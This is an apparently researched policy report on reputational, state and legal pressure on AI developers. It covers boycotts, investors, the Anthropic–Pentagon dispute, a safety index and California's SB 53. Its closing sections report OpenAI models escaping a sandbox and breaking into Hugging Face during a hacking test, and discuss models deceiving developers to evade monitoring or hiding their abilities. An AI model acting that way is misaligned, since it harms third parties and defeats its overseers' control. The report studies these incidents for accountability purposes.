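Facebook's top 100 advertisers cut their July spending by 12 per cent, according to *More Than 1,000 Companies Boycotted Facebook. Did It Work?* (Hsu and Lutz, 2020). IBTimes reported that the top 100 had provided 16 per cent of Facebook's revenue in the previous quarter. Together, these figures imply a loss of about 2 per cent of revenue, even if nobody else bought the empty advertising space. This is a rough estimate because the two figures may not cover the same companies or countries.

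Advertisers' spending on Facebook and Instagram in North America fell by 31.6 per cent in the first week of July 2020 from the week before, according to eMarketer's *Despite media attention, this summer’s Facebook ad boycott*, but the drop didn't last. Mark Zuckerberg had reportedly told staff that the advertisers would be back "soon enough", and most of them did return. Facebook's revenue for the three months that included the boycott rose 22 per cent to $21.5 billion, Fortune (2020) reported. Advertising was recovering from the first shock of the pandemic, which could have hidden some of the damage.

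Twitter, a much smaller company, seems to have suffered more. eMarketer reports that its advertising revenue fell 15 per cent year on year in the last three weeks of June, and that Twitter blamed advertisers' protests about how social platforms handled hate speech. Its revenue also recovered quickly. The comparison fits the argument about dominance, although the pandemic may have affected the two companies differently.

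Facebook made some concessions even though it lost little money. Jonathan Greenblatt of the Anti-Defamation League, one of the campaign's leaders, pointed to the appointment of a civil-rights leader and to new teams studying racial bias, according to Fox Business' *Some Facebook ad boycotters return*. Facebook also banned Holocaust denial that autumn. Facebook may have had other reasons, but if the boycott contributed, it worked as voice, through publicity and embarrassment.

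OpenAI now sells advertising too. 吳 reports that tracked spending on ChatGPT advertisements rose 165 per cent in the third quarter of 2026, to nearly 0.5 per cent of US digital advertising, and that Expedia and Capital One were the largest buyers. For now, campaigners could probably reach OpenAI's main advertisers more easily than Facebook's. That advantage would shrink if millions of small businesses began to advertise on ChatGPT.

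### Staff and recruits

A company that dominates its product market may still have to compete for workers. OpenAI already had the best-known AI assistant when it backed down over its exit agreements, but its researchers could still get jobs at rival companies. Executives' public statements may also be aimed partly at their own staff. Kellogg Insight's *In an Era of Easy Outrage, When Should Brands Take a Stand?* describes Apple's public opposition to a ban in North Carolina as partly a message of support to its employees.

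Staff who leave, unlike customers who leave, take inside knowledge and objections with them, and those most worried about safety are likely to go first. The company might then become more agreeable to work for but less careful. Resignations are most useful when the people leaving explain why, or when the company fears losing more staff.

Researchers have this power because they are scarce, and that may not last. If one developer moved so far ahead that nobody could do leading research anywhere else, it would dominate the labour market as well. If AI systems took over most of the research, losing staff would hurt a company less. The evidence that staff have this power is also thin, since it rests mainly on the exit agreements and on Dario Amodei's account of what recruits tell rival companies.

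### Investors

Investors can sell their shares (exit) or vote against the directors (voice), but Anthropic's plan for selling shares to the public leaves them with little except exit. *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) describes the filing of 26 October 2026, under which a company owned by Anthropic's seven co-founders will hold a single special share with 50.1 per cent of the vote on almost everything. Public shareholders will divide the other 49.9 per cent, however many shares they buy. According to the filing, they "generally will not be able to affect the outcome of any matter".

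A separate body, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, holds a single share and elects a majority of the board. The founders' share follows the public vote only if no majority of founders agrees on how to use it. It disappears after 90 days with fewer than three of the seven founders still at the company.

Public shareholders could still punish Anthropic by selling. A lower share price would reduce the value of the founders' holdings, about 240 million shares each, and make it harder to raise money or to pay staff in shares. But investors have seldom avoided companies with more than one class of share. Lichtenberg cites data showing that 15 of the 31 technology companies that went public in the United States in 2025 had such a structure. Since 1980, shares in technology companies with this structure have outperformed comparable shares by about 19 percentage points over their first three years. Investors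 who expect those returns have a reason to accept weak voting rights.

Giving shareholders little power is not necessarily bad for safety. Some of Anthropic's investors wanted Amodei to talk less about the dangers of AI, and the founders' control makes it easier to refuse them. But if the founders and trustees became careless, public shareholders could do little except sell.

The case of X, formerly Twitter, suggests that a company may become less transparent when it no longer answers to public shareholders. Global Voices' *A decade of digital rights* reports that X's transparency fell far more than that of other companies in the 2025 Ranking Digital Rights index. The fall coincided with the company's move from public to private ownership and the elimination of its human rights team. But Elon Musk, the new owner, changed many things at once, so the loss of public shareholders may not have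 been the main cause.

### Voters and officials

A rich company could try to protect itself from a bad reputation by influencing elections. Leading the Future, a network of super PACs (committees that can raise and spend unlimited sums on campaigns), wants light regulation and a national law that overrides state laws. Its largest donors include the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. Stan (2026) reports in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* that the network spent $4.8 million on Darline Graham, the state's Republican Senate candidate. Graham lost to Annie Andrews, who had nicknamed her "Data Center Darline".

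*The AI Factions* (Gage, 2026) reports that Leading the Future, an industry-funded group, lost all three competitive general-election races it entered. It had done better in a New York primary in June, when it spent more than $8.1 million against Alex Bores, who co-wrote the state's AI safety law, and Bores lost. The industry's money may have helped defeat him, but voters still chose a candidate, Micah Lasher, who had also campaigned on AI safety.

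AI companies funded both sides in these elections. Anthropic gave $40 million to Public First, a rival network that wants stronger safeguards. Of the $72.3 million that Gage counts in spending by AI-focused super PACs, only $27.9 million came from the side that wants light regulation. Many of the winners were Democrats in a year when their party gained more than 40 House seats, and Public First's Republicans mostly lost too. This makes it hard to tell how much either side's money achieved.

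AI super PACs were nevertheless changing their approach before the vote because of a backlash in both parties, as Sledge (2026) reported at the time in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*. Voters then opposed data centres in 40 of 41 local ballot measures. Hashim (2026) argues in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* that AI did not decide most people's votes, but that members of Congress will now fear the industry's money less. If so, a dominant developer cannot count on campaign spending to keep officials quiet.

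Voting also avoids switching costs. A customer who wants to punish OpenAI has to give up ChatGPT, but a voter can keep using it every day and still support a strict law. Market dominance gives a company no direct control over how people vote, though it may have other ways to influence officials, especially if the government depends on its products.

### Models that stay inside the company

AI companies can also escape pressure in a way that most businesses cannot. A developer can keep its strongest model for its own use, for example to write software or help design the next model. It then needs fewer customers, so a boycott threatens less of its income. Outsiders also have fewer chances to discover misconduct, because users and independent testers have no access to the model, and public benchmarks such as Gray Swan's cannot include it. Developers usually publish system cards when they release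 a model, so an unreleased model may not have one.

OpenAI's incidents in 2026 show that accountability depends heavily on luck and on the company's own disclosures. The Hugging Face break-in happened to harm another company, which had its own reasons to investigate. OpenAI described its September training pause long after it ended, and a company that cared less about its reputation might have said nothing.

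Secrecy of this kind is currently expensive because developers need a great deal of money for computing power, and they get much of it from customers and from investors who expect customers. A company could do without both only if its internal models earned enough in some other way, perhaps by trading or by inventing products, and it would still need chips, electricity and some trusted staff. Outside evaluators with employee-like access could report on internal models, but METR's team has that access at Anthropic because the company chose to grant it.

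### Why a larger company may have more to fear

Growth can also make reputation more powerful. Journalists pay more attention to a well-known company, which raises *p*. Activists get more publicity by choosing a famous target. A larger company also has more value to lose, which raises *L*. Dominance therefore weakens reputation overall only if *a* falls faster than *p* and *L* rise.

Suppose a breach has a 50 per cent chance of being exposed and threatens a company with a loss of $1 billion, of which audiences would impose 20 per cent. The expected cost of the breach is $100 million. If the company then becomes dominant, and the chance of exposure rises to 80 per cent and the threatened loss to $5 billion, audiences need to impose only 2.5 per cent of that loss to keep the expected cost at $100 million (0.8 × 0.025 × $5 billion). Their willingness to act could therefore fall to an eighth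 of its earlier level without reducing the expected cost. But if the company's gain from a breach also grows fivefold, audiences must impose 12.5 per cent to deter it equally well.

The best evidence for this more hopeful view comes from Brayden King, an organisations researcher at Northwestern University, who examined American boycotts reported in newspapers between 1990 and 2005. The typical boycott has little effect on sales, according to Northwestern IPR's *Do Boycotts Work?*, but it can still damage a company's reputation. Commetric (2020) reports that about 25 per cent of the boycotts with national media attention won concessions, and that the target's share price fell by nearly 1 per cent for each day of national coverage.

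King (2011), in *The Tactical Disruptiveness of Social Movements*, distinguishes two kinds of damage a campaign can do to a company. Market disruption makes it harder for the company to gain and use resources such as sales income. Mediated disruption harms its image when the press and others repeat the campaign's claims. A dominant company may be well protected from market disruption but still vulnerable to bad coverage, which would explain why Facebook made concessions while its revenue was rising.

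A 1 per cent fall is also a larger sum at a larger company. At a valuation of $2 trillion, it would be $20 billion. An AI company probably won't lose that much every time it gets bad press, since these companies are in the news constantly and share prices can recover. The 25 per cent success rate is probably too high for boycotts in general, because most never get national coverage.

King's findings do not all suggest that large companies are more likely to give in. According to *Brayden King*, civilresistance.info's summary of one of the studies, success is more likely when the target has already suffered attacks on its reputation and declining sales. Dominant companies attract plenty of attacks, but their sales are often growing, as Facebook's were. But King told the Kellogg School of Management that highly admired companies do better to concede early, because they have more to lose. Anthropic's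 quick promise to rewrite its leaked bill fits that advice, though Anthropic was not dominant.

### How to tell which view is right

Existing rankings do not settle whether dominance weakens reputational pressure. Alphabet, Meta and Amazon take two-thirds of online advertising revenue, and the 2025 Ranking Digital Rights index found that the largest American platforms were mostly continuing with "business as usual", as one would expect if dominance did weaken it. But Global Voices also reports that Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent, which are very powerful in China, became more open about their governance. X, which is far smaller than Meta or Alphabet, had the worst decline.

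A better test would compare companies after similar scandals that received similar amounts of news coverage. If dominance weakens reputation, companies with fewer good rivals should lose fewer customers and make fewer or slower concessions. If visibility matters more, coverage should predict concessions and the lack of rivals should make little difference. Researchers would have to measure whether customers have real alternatives, because a company can be very large and still face strong competition.

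Researchers could also follow one company over time. ChatGPT's market share has fallen since early 2025, so if the availability of alternatives matters, its users should become more willing to leave after a scandal. Tools that transfer an assistant's memory to a rival allow another test. If users in one country get such a tool before users elsewhere, and then leave in greater numbers after the same bad news, switching costs were probably keeping them from leaving.

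To study staff power, researchers could compare periods when rival laboratories are hiring with periods when they are not. If fewer staff resign over safety and companies answer internal complaints more slowly when jobs are scarce, then staff power depends on alternatives too. For internal models, researchers could compare how long companies take to disclose incidents involving released and unreleased systems. They would have to allow for incidents that never become public, which are probably more common when outsiders can't see the model.

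## What happens to reputational pressure when a state backs or punishes a company?

A government can protect a company from a bad reputation even when the company has many rivals. It can buy what other customers refuse to buy, keep the company's conduct secret, or treat critics as enemies of the country. It can also punish a company for conduct that other people admire, as the US government did to Anthropic in 2026. But state protection seems to work mainly at home. AI companies with ties to a state have also responded differently to outside scrutiny.

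### How a state changes the calculation

A state can change every term in the deterrence condition, p × a × L > g, where p is the chance of exposure, a is the share of the threatened loss L that audiences impose, and g is the gain from a breach.

| What the state does | Effect on the company | Term that changes |
|---|---|---|
| Replaces lost money or customers | A boycott costs it less. | L falls |
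| Keeps its conduct secret | Outsiders discover fewer breaches. | p falls |
| Silences its critics | Fewer people disclose or object. | p and a fall |
| Recasts criticism as disloyalty or foreign attack | Audiences reject the criticism, or are afraid to act on it. | a falls |
| Punishes conduct that other audiences admire | Keeping a promise becomes expensive. | g rises |

One measure can have several of these effects. For example, a classified contract brings in money and makes it a crime for staff to describe the work.

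A state's punishment can outweigh reputational pressure even if audiences care as much as ever. Suppose a company has promised to keep its model out of autonomous weapons. Breaking the promise would win a $150 million contract but cost $200 million in lost staff and customers, so the company keeps it. The government then threatens measures that would cost the company $1 billion if it refuses the contract. If the company sees a 30 per cent chance that the measures survive in court, refusing has an expected cost of $300 million. Giving in now gains the company $450 million, counting both the contract and the avoided cost, so it breaks its promise. If the measures had only a 3 per cent chance of surviving, the gain would be $180 million and the company would keep its promise.

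### What research on governments suggests

Most research on states and shame is about governments themselves. Grant and Keohane argue that donors and international bodies can hold poor, dependent states to account through their budgets. Outsiders have much less influence over a great power. They can criticise it and damage its reputation, but this may achieve little if the state has ample resources, including force, and its own public doesn't mind foreign criticism. Grant and Keohane give the example of the United States in 2003, when France, Germany and Russia tried to deny legitimacy to its attack on Iraq. They add that reputation is hard to use against a state when there is no firm consensus on what counts as legitimate behaviour.

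A company backed by a state can gain some of the state's immunity to reputational pressure. Government contracts give it resources that do not depend on public approval, and national pride can make customers ignore foreign critics. The lack of consensus also matters for AI, since people disagree about whether a developer that refuses military work is being responsible or disloyal.

Shaming can also change a government's behaviour without improving it overall. In *Sticks and Stones* (2008), the political scientist Emilie Hafner-Burton examined 145 countries between 1975 and 2000. Governments publicly criticised for human rights abuses often reduced some abuses but continued or increased others. Some may have been unable to control every abuse, while others seem to have offset a concession in one area with repression in another. A government might hold an election, for instance, and then terrorise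 the opposition. An AI company could similarly publish a better safety framework while moving its riskiest work into secret contracts.

Rochelle Terman, in *The Geopolitics of Shaming* (2023), argues that the effect of criticism depends on who makes it. A leader can dismiss criticism from a rival country as hostile, and may win support at home by defying it. Criticism from a friendly country is harder to dismiss, but friendly countries criticise less because they want to protect the relationship. By this reasoning, a Chinese developer would take a Chinese scientist's criticism more seriously than an American institute's. The AI Safety Index has one reviewer based in China, Yi Zeng, but individual reviewers' grades are confidential, so outsiders can't use them to test this idea.

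These findings only partly apply to companies. An AI researcher can join a rival firm within weeks, which is much easier than moving to another country, and a boycott can bankrupt a company but rarely a government. The findings should apply best to a developer that depends mainly on contracts from its own state, and worst to one that sells around the world. The statistics also have a weakness, because the governments that attract the most criticism may already have been heading toward worse abuses.

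### Anthropic refuses the Pentagon

American defence and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's Claude since 2024. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), the Pentagon gave Anthropic a top secret clearance after 18 months of vetting. In July 2025 the two made a further agreement worth up to $200 million over two years. Anthropic's terms for the Pentagon had always barred lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans.

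That autumn the Pentagon asked Anthropic to allow "all lawful uses" instead. Anthropic dropped most of its remaining restrictions but kept those two. It argued that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous weapons, and that those who wrote existing law did not anticipate what AI can do with surveillance data. It also offered several times to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

The table shows what happened in 2026. The dates of the Washington case are from Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

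| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 24 February | Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gives Anthropic three days to accept all lawful uses. |
| 26 February | Dario Amodei publicly refuses. |
| 27 February | President Trump tells all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products. Hegseth bars military contractors from any business with the company. |
| 3 March | Hegseth formally designates Anthropic a "supply chain risk". |
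| 9 March | Anthropic sues in San Francisco and Washington, because the Pentagon has used two different laws. |
| 26 March | The San Francisco court suspends the measures. |
| 8 April | The Washington appeals court refuses to suspend the designation under the other law. |
| 27 August | The San Francisco court rules for Anthropic. |
| 25 September | The Washington court rules for the Pentagon, 2–1. |
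| 13 October | Anthropic asks the full Washington court to rehear the case. |

The government's actions were hard to reconcile with a real fear of Anthropic. At the February meeting, Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities". He threatened either to label the company a danger to national security or to force it to supply the Pentagon because it was essential to national security. The day after the formal designation, the Pentagon's negotiator, Emil Michael, told Amodei in an email about the contract, "I think we are very close here".

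#### Criticism as disloyalty

The law at issue in San Francisco defines a supply chain risk as the risk that "an adversary" may sabotage or subvert a national security system. Croxton (2026) notes in *Anthropic loses legal fight to shed DOD's designation as a 'supply-chain risk'* that the label more typically goes to companies suspected of ties to hostile governments. A dispute about a product's reliability had become one about loyalty to the country. Trump called Anthropic a "radical left, woke company", and Hegseth accused it of "betrayal" and promised to replace it with "a better and more patriotic service".

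Michael's memorandum justifying the designation cited Anthropic's public statements as one reason its risk had grown, saying the company had begun "engaging in an increasingly hostile manner through the press". If talking to reporters can make a supplier a security risk, other suppliers have a strong reason to keep quiet. Trade associations told the San Francisco court that their members feared similar treatment. In another brief, 38 employees of major AI companies warned that the measures would chill professional debate. These employees still signed the brief, so the measures had evidently not silenced everyone.

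#### Two courts, two answers

The government argued that it had punished Anthropic for its position on the contract, not for its public statements. It pointed out that Anthropic had campaigned for AI safety for years, and that the measures came only after the company refused the Pentagon's terms. Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco rejected this argument. She found no mention of a supply chain risk in the record until after the dispute became public, and the punishment came the day after Amodei's statement. The government had also conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other AI model whose inner workings are opaque. Lin ruled that the Pentagon was free to choose another supplier but had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its criticism.

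The Washington court reached the opposite conclusion about the other designation. Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reports that the majority rejected the claim of retaliation and found the label reasonable, given Anthropic's refusal. Judge Gregory Katsas raised the possibility that overly constrained models could shut down during a military operation. *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk* (Huamani, 2026) quotes him as writing that the Pentagon "reasonably feared" that Anthropic might manipulate Claude's design.

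Anthropic had a good answer to the fear that it could interfere with a model the Pentagon was already using. Lin's order records unrebutted evidence that the company cannot access, alter or shut down a model once the Pentagon has installed it. The Pentagon and its cloud providers also test each model before it is installed. But testing is a weaker answer to the fear that a developer could train a model to avoid certain tasks, because the tests might not detect that behavior.

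Thayer (2026), who supports the government, accepts in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* that a company may criticise the government and decline its business. But he argues that Lin gave too little weight to the uncertainty that arises when a vital supplier reserves control over lawful military uses. That uncertainty is a good reason for the Pentagon to stop buying Claude, but a much weaker justification for Hegseth's order that military contractors stop all business with Anthropic, including work unrelated to defence.

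#### Admiration and fear

The public response was divided. Consumers uninstalled ChatGPT and downloaded Claude, but this had little effect on OpenAI. Anthropic also won support from people it does not usually rely on. The docket in Washington lists briefs from 149 former judges, retired senior officers, Catholic theologians, civil liberties groups, and staff of OpenAI and Google writing as individuals.

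Business customers were more worried. More than a hundred contacted Anthropic to express what it called "deep fear, confusion, and doubt" about associating with the company. One partner with a multimillion-dollar contract switched to a rival's model for its work with the Food and Drug Administration, which has nothing to do with weapons. These customers may have admired Anthropic's refusal and still decided that buying from it was too risky.

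Anthropic told the court that the full measures could cut its 2026 revenue by "multiple billions of dollars". Even $2 billion would be ten times the maximum value of its Pentagon agreement, so most of the threat came from the government's influence over other buyers rather than the loss of the contract. The injunction of 26 March prevented much of this damage, so the estimate remains a forecast, and Anthropic had a reason to make it large.

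#### The position at the end of 2026

Anthropic has won one case and is losing the other. According to Huamani, the September ruling lets the Pentagon keep removing Claude from its systems and bar its use in Defense Department work. *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (Constantin, 2026) describes the request for a rehearing, which was still pending in November. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, Morse (2026) expects the full court to grant the request because it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018.

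The rest of the government has been friendlier. In April, after Anthropic announced its Mythos model, senior White House officials discussed working with the company, and the National Security Agency and NASA reportedly began using the model. In early September, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told Axios, "We trust Anthropic", and said the company had "done what we asked". *Top Pentagon official reaffirms Anthropic blacklist despite Lutnick comments* (Curi, 2026) reports that Michael replied the next day that the company was still a supply chain risk. A developer can apparently survive a good deal of official anger if officials want its model, but a company with a weaker product might not have that protection.

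Nothing public suggests that Anthropic dropped its two limits, but Curi reports that it gave its co-founder Tom Brown a larger role in dealing with the White House after personality differences under Amodei had made the dispute worse. Later that month, Anthropic signed the White House accord. Both moves could be ordinary diplomacy, or the pressure may have worked on everything except the two limits.

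In its share prospectus, Anthropic warns investors that government actions and attitudes could reduce its revenue and harm its reputation (Business Standard, *Anthropic warns govt actions could hurt revenue, customer relationships*, 2026). It also warns of "political backlash" over its position on AI safety (Stanciuc, *Anthropic IPO filing warns of ‘political backlash’ over AI safety*, 2026) and lists Amodei's own reputation as a risk (Nolan, *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, 2026). Companies list even unlikely risks in such documents to protect themselves from lawsuits, but in this case the government had already acted.

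### What secrecy hides

Lin's order helps explain why Amodei did not know what part, if any, Claude had played in the strike on a school in Minab, Iran. Anthropic cannot see the Pentagon's prompts, and its terms are purely contractual, with no technical means of enforcement. If the Pentagon broke those terms, Anthropic might find out only from a leak.

This makes the company's promise a much weaker basis for accountability. Neither Anthropic nor a customer who chose Claude for its limits on military use can check whether those limits hold. Anthropic's inability to check helped it in San Francisco, because a company that cannot reach its models in use cannot sabotage them either.

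Even full disclosure might not have shown a breach of Anthropic's red lines. Sabina Nong, who led the evidence-gathering for the AI Safety Index, told Krishan (2026), in *The “Safest” AI Company Is Reportedly Linked to a Strike*, that a mistake by Claude in that strike would still not have crossed them. The red lines prohibit certain uses, such as weapons that choose targets without a human, but not particular outcomes. The index's reviewers criticised Anthropic over the reported link anyway. The government thought Anthropic refused too much and some safety experts thought it should have refused more, so the company lost standing with both.

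### xAI's government business

xAI got an F in the index while it was doing business with the US government. In July 2025 the Pentagon's AI office gave it an agreement with the same $200 million ceiling as Anthropic's. That September, the General Services Administration, which buys for federal agencies, arranged for them to use Grok for 42 cents per agency over 18 months. On 12 January 2026, during the scandal over Grok's sexualised images, Hegseth announced that Grok would operate inside the Pentagon's networks.

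These deals did not obviously replace lost income. A thousand agencies paying 42 cents each would bring in $420, and the Pentagon's figure is a maximum, not a guaranteed payment. The endorsement may have been worth more, because a business customer worried about Grok could now point out that the American military had accepted it.

But the endorsement did not protect xAI from regulators in London and Jakarta, or from California's attorney general. Ofcom opened its investigation on the day of Hegseth's announcement, and X tightened its limits on Grok's image editing two days later.

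Government business also does not explain very well why xAI stopped answering the index's survey, since the company answered it for the December 2025 edition, five months after its Pentagon agreement. The later announcement about Grok might have made xAI care less about outside opinion. A simpler explanation is that the company may have had nobody to answer the questions, as the Future of Life Institute found no evidence of a meaningful safety team there.

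The government's choices were almost the reverse of the index's ranking, since it welcomed Grok into the Pentagon less than seven weeks before it expelled Claude. But the Pentagon wanted a supplier that would accept its terms and was not choosing on safety grades. OpenAI, which ranked second in the index, also made a deal.

### Chinese developers and Mistral

Ties to a state do not necessarily make a company indifferent to its reputation. The institute describes all six Western companies in the index as having sought defence partnerships, and four of them still answered its survey. Mistral and xAI did not. Mistral's shareholders also include Bpifrance, the French public investment bank.

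The Chinese companies were divided too. Z.ai answered, while Alibaba Cloud and DeepSeek did not. Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud both deny American allegations of military ties, so the allegations cannot explain why only Z.ai answered.

| Company | Answered the survey | Current harms | Existential safety | Overall score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta | Yes | D- | F | 1.32 |
| Z.ai | Yes | C- | F | 0.88 |
| Alibaba Cloud | No | C- | F | 0.87 |
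| xAI | No | F | F | 0.65 |
| DeepSeek | No | D- | F | 0.47 |
| Mistral | No | F | F | 0.33 |

Answering a survey is only a rough sign that a company cares about its reputation. A company might answer because an employee has time, or refuse because its lawyers object. Replying also seems to have done little for Z.ai's score, which was only 0.01 higher than Alibaba Cloud's. Nine companies are too few to rule out a weaker effect of state ties, especially since the institute had no common measure of how close each company is to its government.

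Mistral's last place does not fit well with the idea that low grades reflect authoritarian government. The company is based in the European Union, which the institute calls a leader in AI safety regulation, yet it failed five of the six domains. The institute says Mistral's leaders consistently play down the most serious risks from AI and sometimes dismiss them. The three companies that failed overall come from three different continents.

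Money and experience could explain the ranking as well as nationality does. Max Tegmark told Krishan that the top three might be good at safety "because they're from America", or because they are the richest and have been at it longest, but he declined to guess which. The two explanations are hard to separate because no Chinese or European developer in the index is as rich as the American leaders.

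### Trust abroad and regulators at home

Companies that export, and governments that want them to, have reason to care what foreigners think. A hospital in Brazil or a bank in Indonesia can choose between American, Chinese and European models, and patriotic arguments from Washington or Beijing will not persuade it. Z.ai may have answered an American institute's survey partly to reassure such customers, although its motive is not public. xAI's retreat over Grok's images is clearer evidence that support at home does not fully protect a company from pressure by foreign governments.

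State backing can damage trust abroad. American officials cite alleged military ties against Chinese companies, and foreign customers can now raise similar doubts about American ones. In June 2026 the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to suspend its Fable 5 model within days of its release, under an export-control directive that cited national security. Similar restrictions later applied to OpenAI's Sol model, so the order was not just part of the quarrel with Anthropic. Foreign businesses that had built products on either model learned that US officials could cut off their access to it.

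A company needs foreign trust less when its customer is its own country's military or when its home market is large enough. This need should therefore restrain a developer with many foreign business customers more than one that depends on defence contracts. Researchers could test this by comparing each company's foreign revenue with how often it answers foreign evaluators.

Domestic regulators may also exert some of the pressure that reputation exerts elsewhere. The institute says the ratings of all three Chinese companies largely reflect China's regulatory environment rather than safety leadership by the companies. A regulator can demand documents that raters never see, and it can punish a company that has no critics. Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud scored higher than Meta on current harms, roughly as one would expect if Chinese rules focus on existing harms. But benchmark results also count in that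 domain, and Alibaba Cloud's were better than the reviewers expected.

But regulation doesn't fully explain these grades. DeepSeek scored barely half as much as Z.ai under the same national rules. Europe's rules did not raise Mistral's grade either, though the institute finished collecting evidence in early June 2026, before some European compliance deadlines. The index's reviewers also received a summary of Chinese law, so they may have given Chinese companies credit for legal duties without anyone checking that the companies were meeting them.

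A regulator enforces the state's priorities, which may differ from the public's. It may care more about political content than about a model that escapes control, and it may be lenient towards a company the government wants to succeed. The index's reviewers said that a developer of highly advanced AI shows "complete passivity" if it leaves existential safety entirely to government guidance. All three Chinese companies failed the existential safety domain. A company that waits for instructions will do little about a danger its government has not yet addressed.

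## Can law, audits and purchasing make a bad reputation costly?

Law, audits and purchasing can make a bad reputation costly regardless of how many people are angry. By December 2026, lawsuits had gone furthest in imposing such costs. California now requires large developers to keep the safety promises they publish, but no fine under that law seems to have become public. Six companies have agreed to hire outside auditors but face no penalty if they don't. There is little public evidence that buyers, insurers or investors use safety ratings.

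The deterrence condition needs an extra term to include such costs. A breach does not pay when

p × (a × L + q × F) > g

Here F is the cost of a penalty, such as a fine or a lost contract, and q is the chance that a known breach leads to it. In the example from the start, a company could gain $200 million by skipping promised tests, with a 50 per cent chance of exposure that would cost it $200 million in lost reputation. If exposure always led to a $1 million fine as well, the expected cost would rise only from $100 million to $100.5 million. If exposure instead carried a 50 per cent chance that a court would take away the whole gain, the expected cost would be $150 million, and the breach would still pay. If the chance of exposure also rose to 70 per cent, the expected cost would be $210 million, and the company would do better to run the tests.

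This may be part of the reason why, in Chatterji and Toffel's study, poor ratings changed firms most in highly regulated industries.

### What California can check and punish

SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026. Its penalties apply to developers that had more than $500 million in revenue the year before and have trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) reproduces the text. Each company writes its own safety framework and must then comply with it. The framework must address ten subjects, including danger thresholds, outside assessment, the security of unreleased models and the risks of using models internally.

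| Duty of a large developer | Violation | Who sees the information |
|---|---|---|
| Publish a safety framework and follow it | Publishing none, or breaking it | The public, apart from redactions |
| Publish a report with each new model, including the results of risk assessments | Leaving out required content | The public, apart from redactions |
| Send summaries of risks from internal use, normally every three months | Not sending them | The state's Office of Emergency Services |
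| Report critical safety incidents within 15 days | Not reporting one | The same office; from 2027 the public gets anonymised totals |
| Be truthful about catastrophic risk and compliance | A materially false or misleading statement, unless reasonable and in good faith | Depends on the statement |

Each violation can cost up to $1 million, depending on its severity. The maximum is 0.2 per cent of the revenue at which a developer counts as large. Only the attorney general can sue for the penalty, so a customer or watchdog who discovers a breach has to persuade that office to sue. The act doesn't specify how to count violations, so a safeguard missing for three months might be one violation or many.

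An earlier bill, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed, was much harsher than SB 53. The Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53* says the bill required annual independent audits and allowed penalties of up to 10 per cent of a model's computing cost for a first violation and 30 per cent for later ones, or $50 million and $150 million for a model that took $500 million of computing power to train. SB 53 itself became weaker after the technology industry lobbied against it, according to Winshell (2025), in *California’s AI Safety Law Beats New York’s to Finish Line*.

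Even with small fines, SB 53 makes a written promise more useful to critics. A company that breaks its framework may now have to defend itself in court as well as in the press. If it changes the framework materially, it must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. But the act does not require a good justification or stop a company from openly weakening a promise. Eight weeks after the act took effect, Anthropic dropped its promise to pause.

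Ziosi (2026) points out in *Trust but Verify* that SB 53 has already inspired similar frameworks in New York and Illinois. New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 matter here mainly because they give officials in more states a reason to compare what a company wrote with what it did. The EU's code of practice is voluntary, but a company that signs the safety chapter has to produce a framework, as xAI eventually did.

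### A dispute over one phrase

The first known allegation under SB 53 concerned GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model that OpenAI released in early February 2026. Sam Altman said it was the first to reach "high" risk for cybersecurity under the company's framework. The Midas Project accused OpenAI of releasing it without the safeguards that the framework requires at that level. Those safeguards are meant to stop a model from deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding its abilities.

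OpenAI replied that it needed those safeguards only when high cyber risk occurs "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods. It believed the model lacked this ability. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*, reports that OpenAI also called the framework's wording "ambiguous" and had tried to clarify it in the safety report published with the model. The company admitted it had no definitive test of long-range autonomy and relied on proxies.

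The Midas Project answered that OpenAI should have clarified its rules before the release. This point is strong, because OpenAI wrote the framework and could have changed it at any time. The Midas Project also said that an earlier, less advanced OpenAI model had already topped benchmarks for autonomous work. This point is weaker, because a model can lead a benchmark without being autonomous enough to be dangerous.

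The attorney general's office would neither confirm nor deny an investigation, and no outcome seems to have become public. SB 53 protects a company that reasonably but wrongly says it has complied, but the protection covers only the statement. If a court read OpenAI's framework as The Midas Project does, the company could still owe a penalty for breaking it.

### An attack that nobody had to report

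California's SB 53 did not require OpenAI to tell the state that its models had broken into Hugging Face, according to KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*. A loss of control counts as a reportable critical safety incident only if it kills or injures someone, and the break-in did neither. A model's deception of its developer to get around monitoring can count even if no one is hurt, but not if it happens during an evaluation designed to elicit that behaviour.

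KQED takes this exclusion to cover OpenAI's test. That is debatable, because OpenAI was measuring how well its models could hack, not whether they would deceive the company. Even if the exclusion doesn't apply, the state would also have to show that the deception materially increased catastrophic risk. Hugging Face, the victim, disclosed the attack on 16 July, and OpenAI acknowledged its role five days later.

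California Attorney General Rob Bonta then announced a formal investigation in August and served a subpoena on 29 September, according to his office's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026). On 16 November he sued OpenAI under California's older, general laws on unfair competition and public nuisance.

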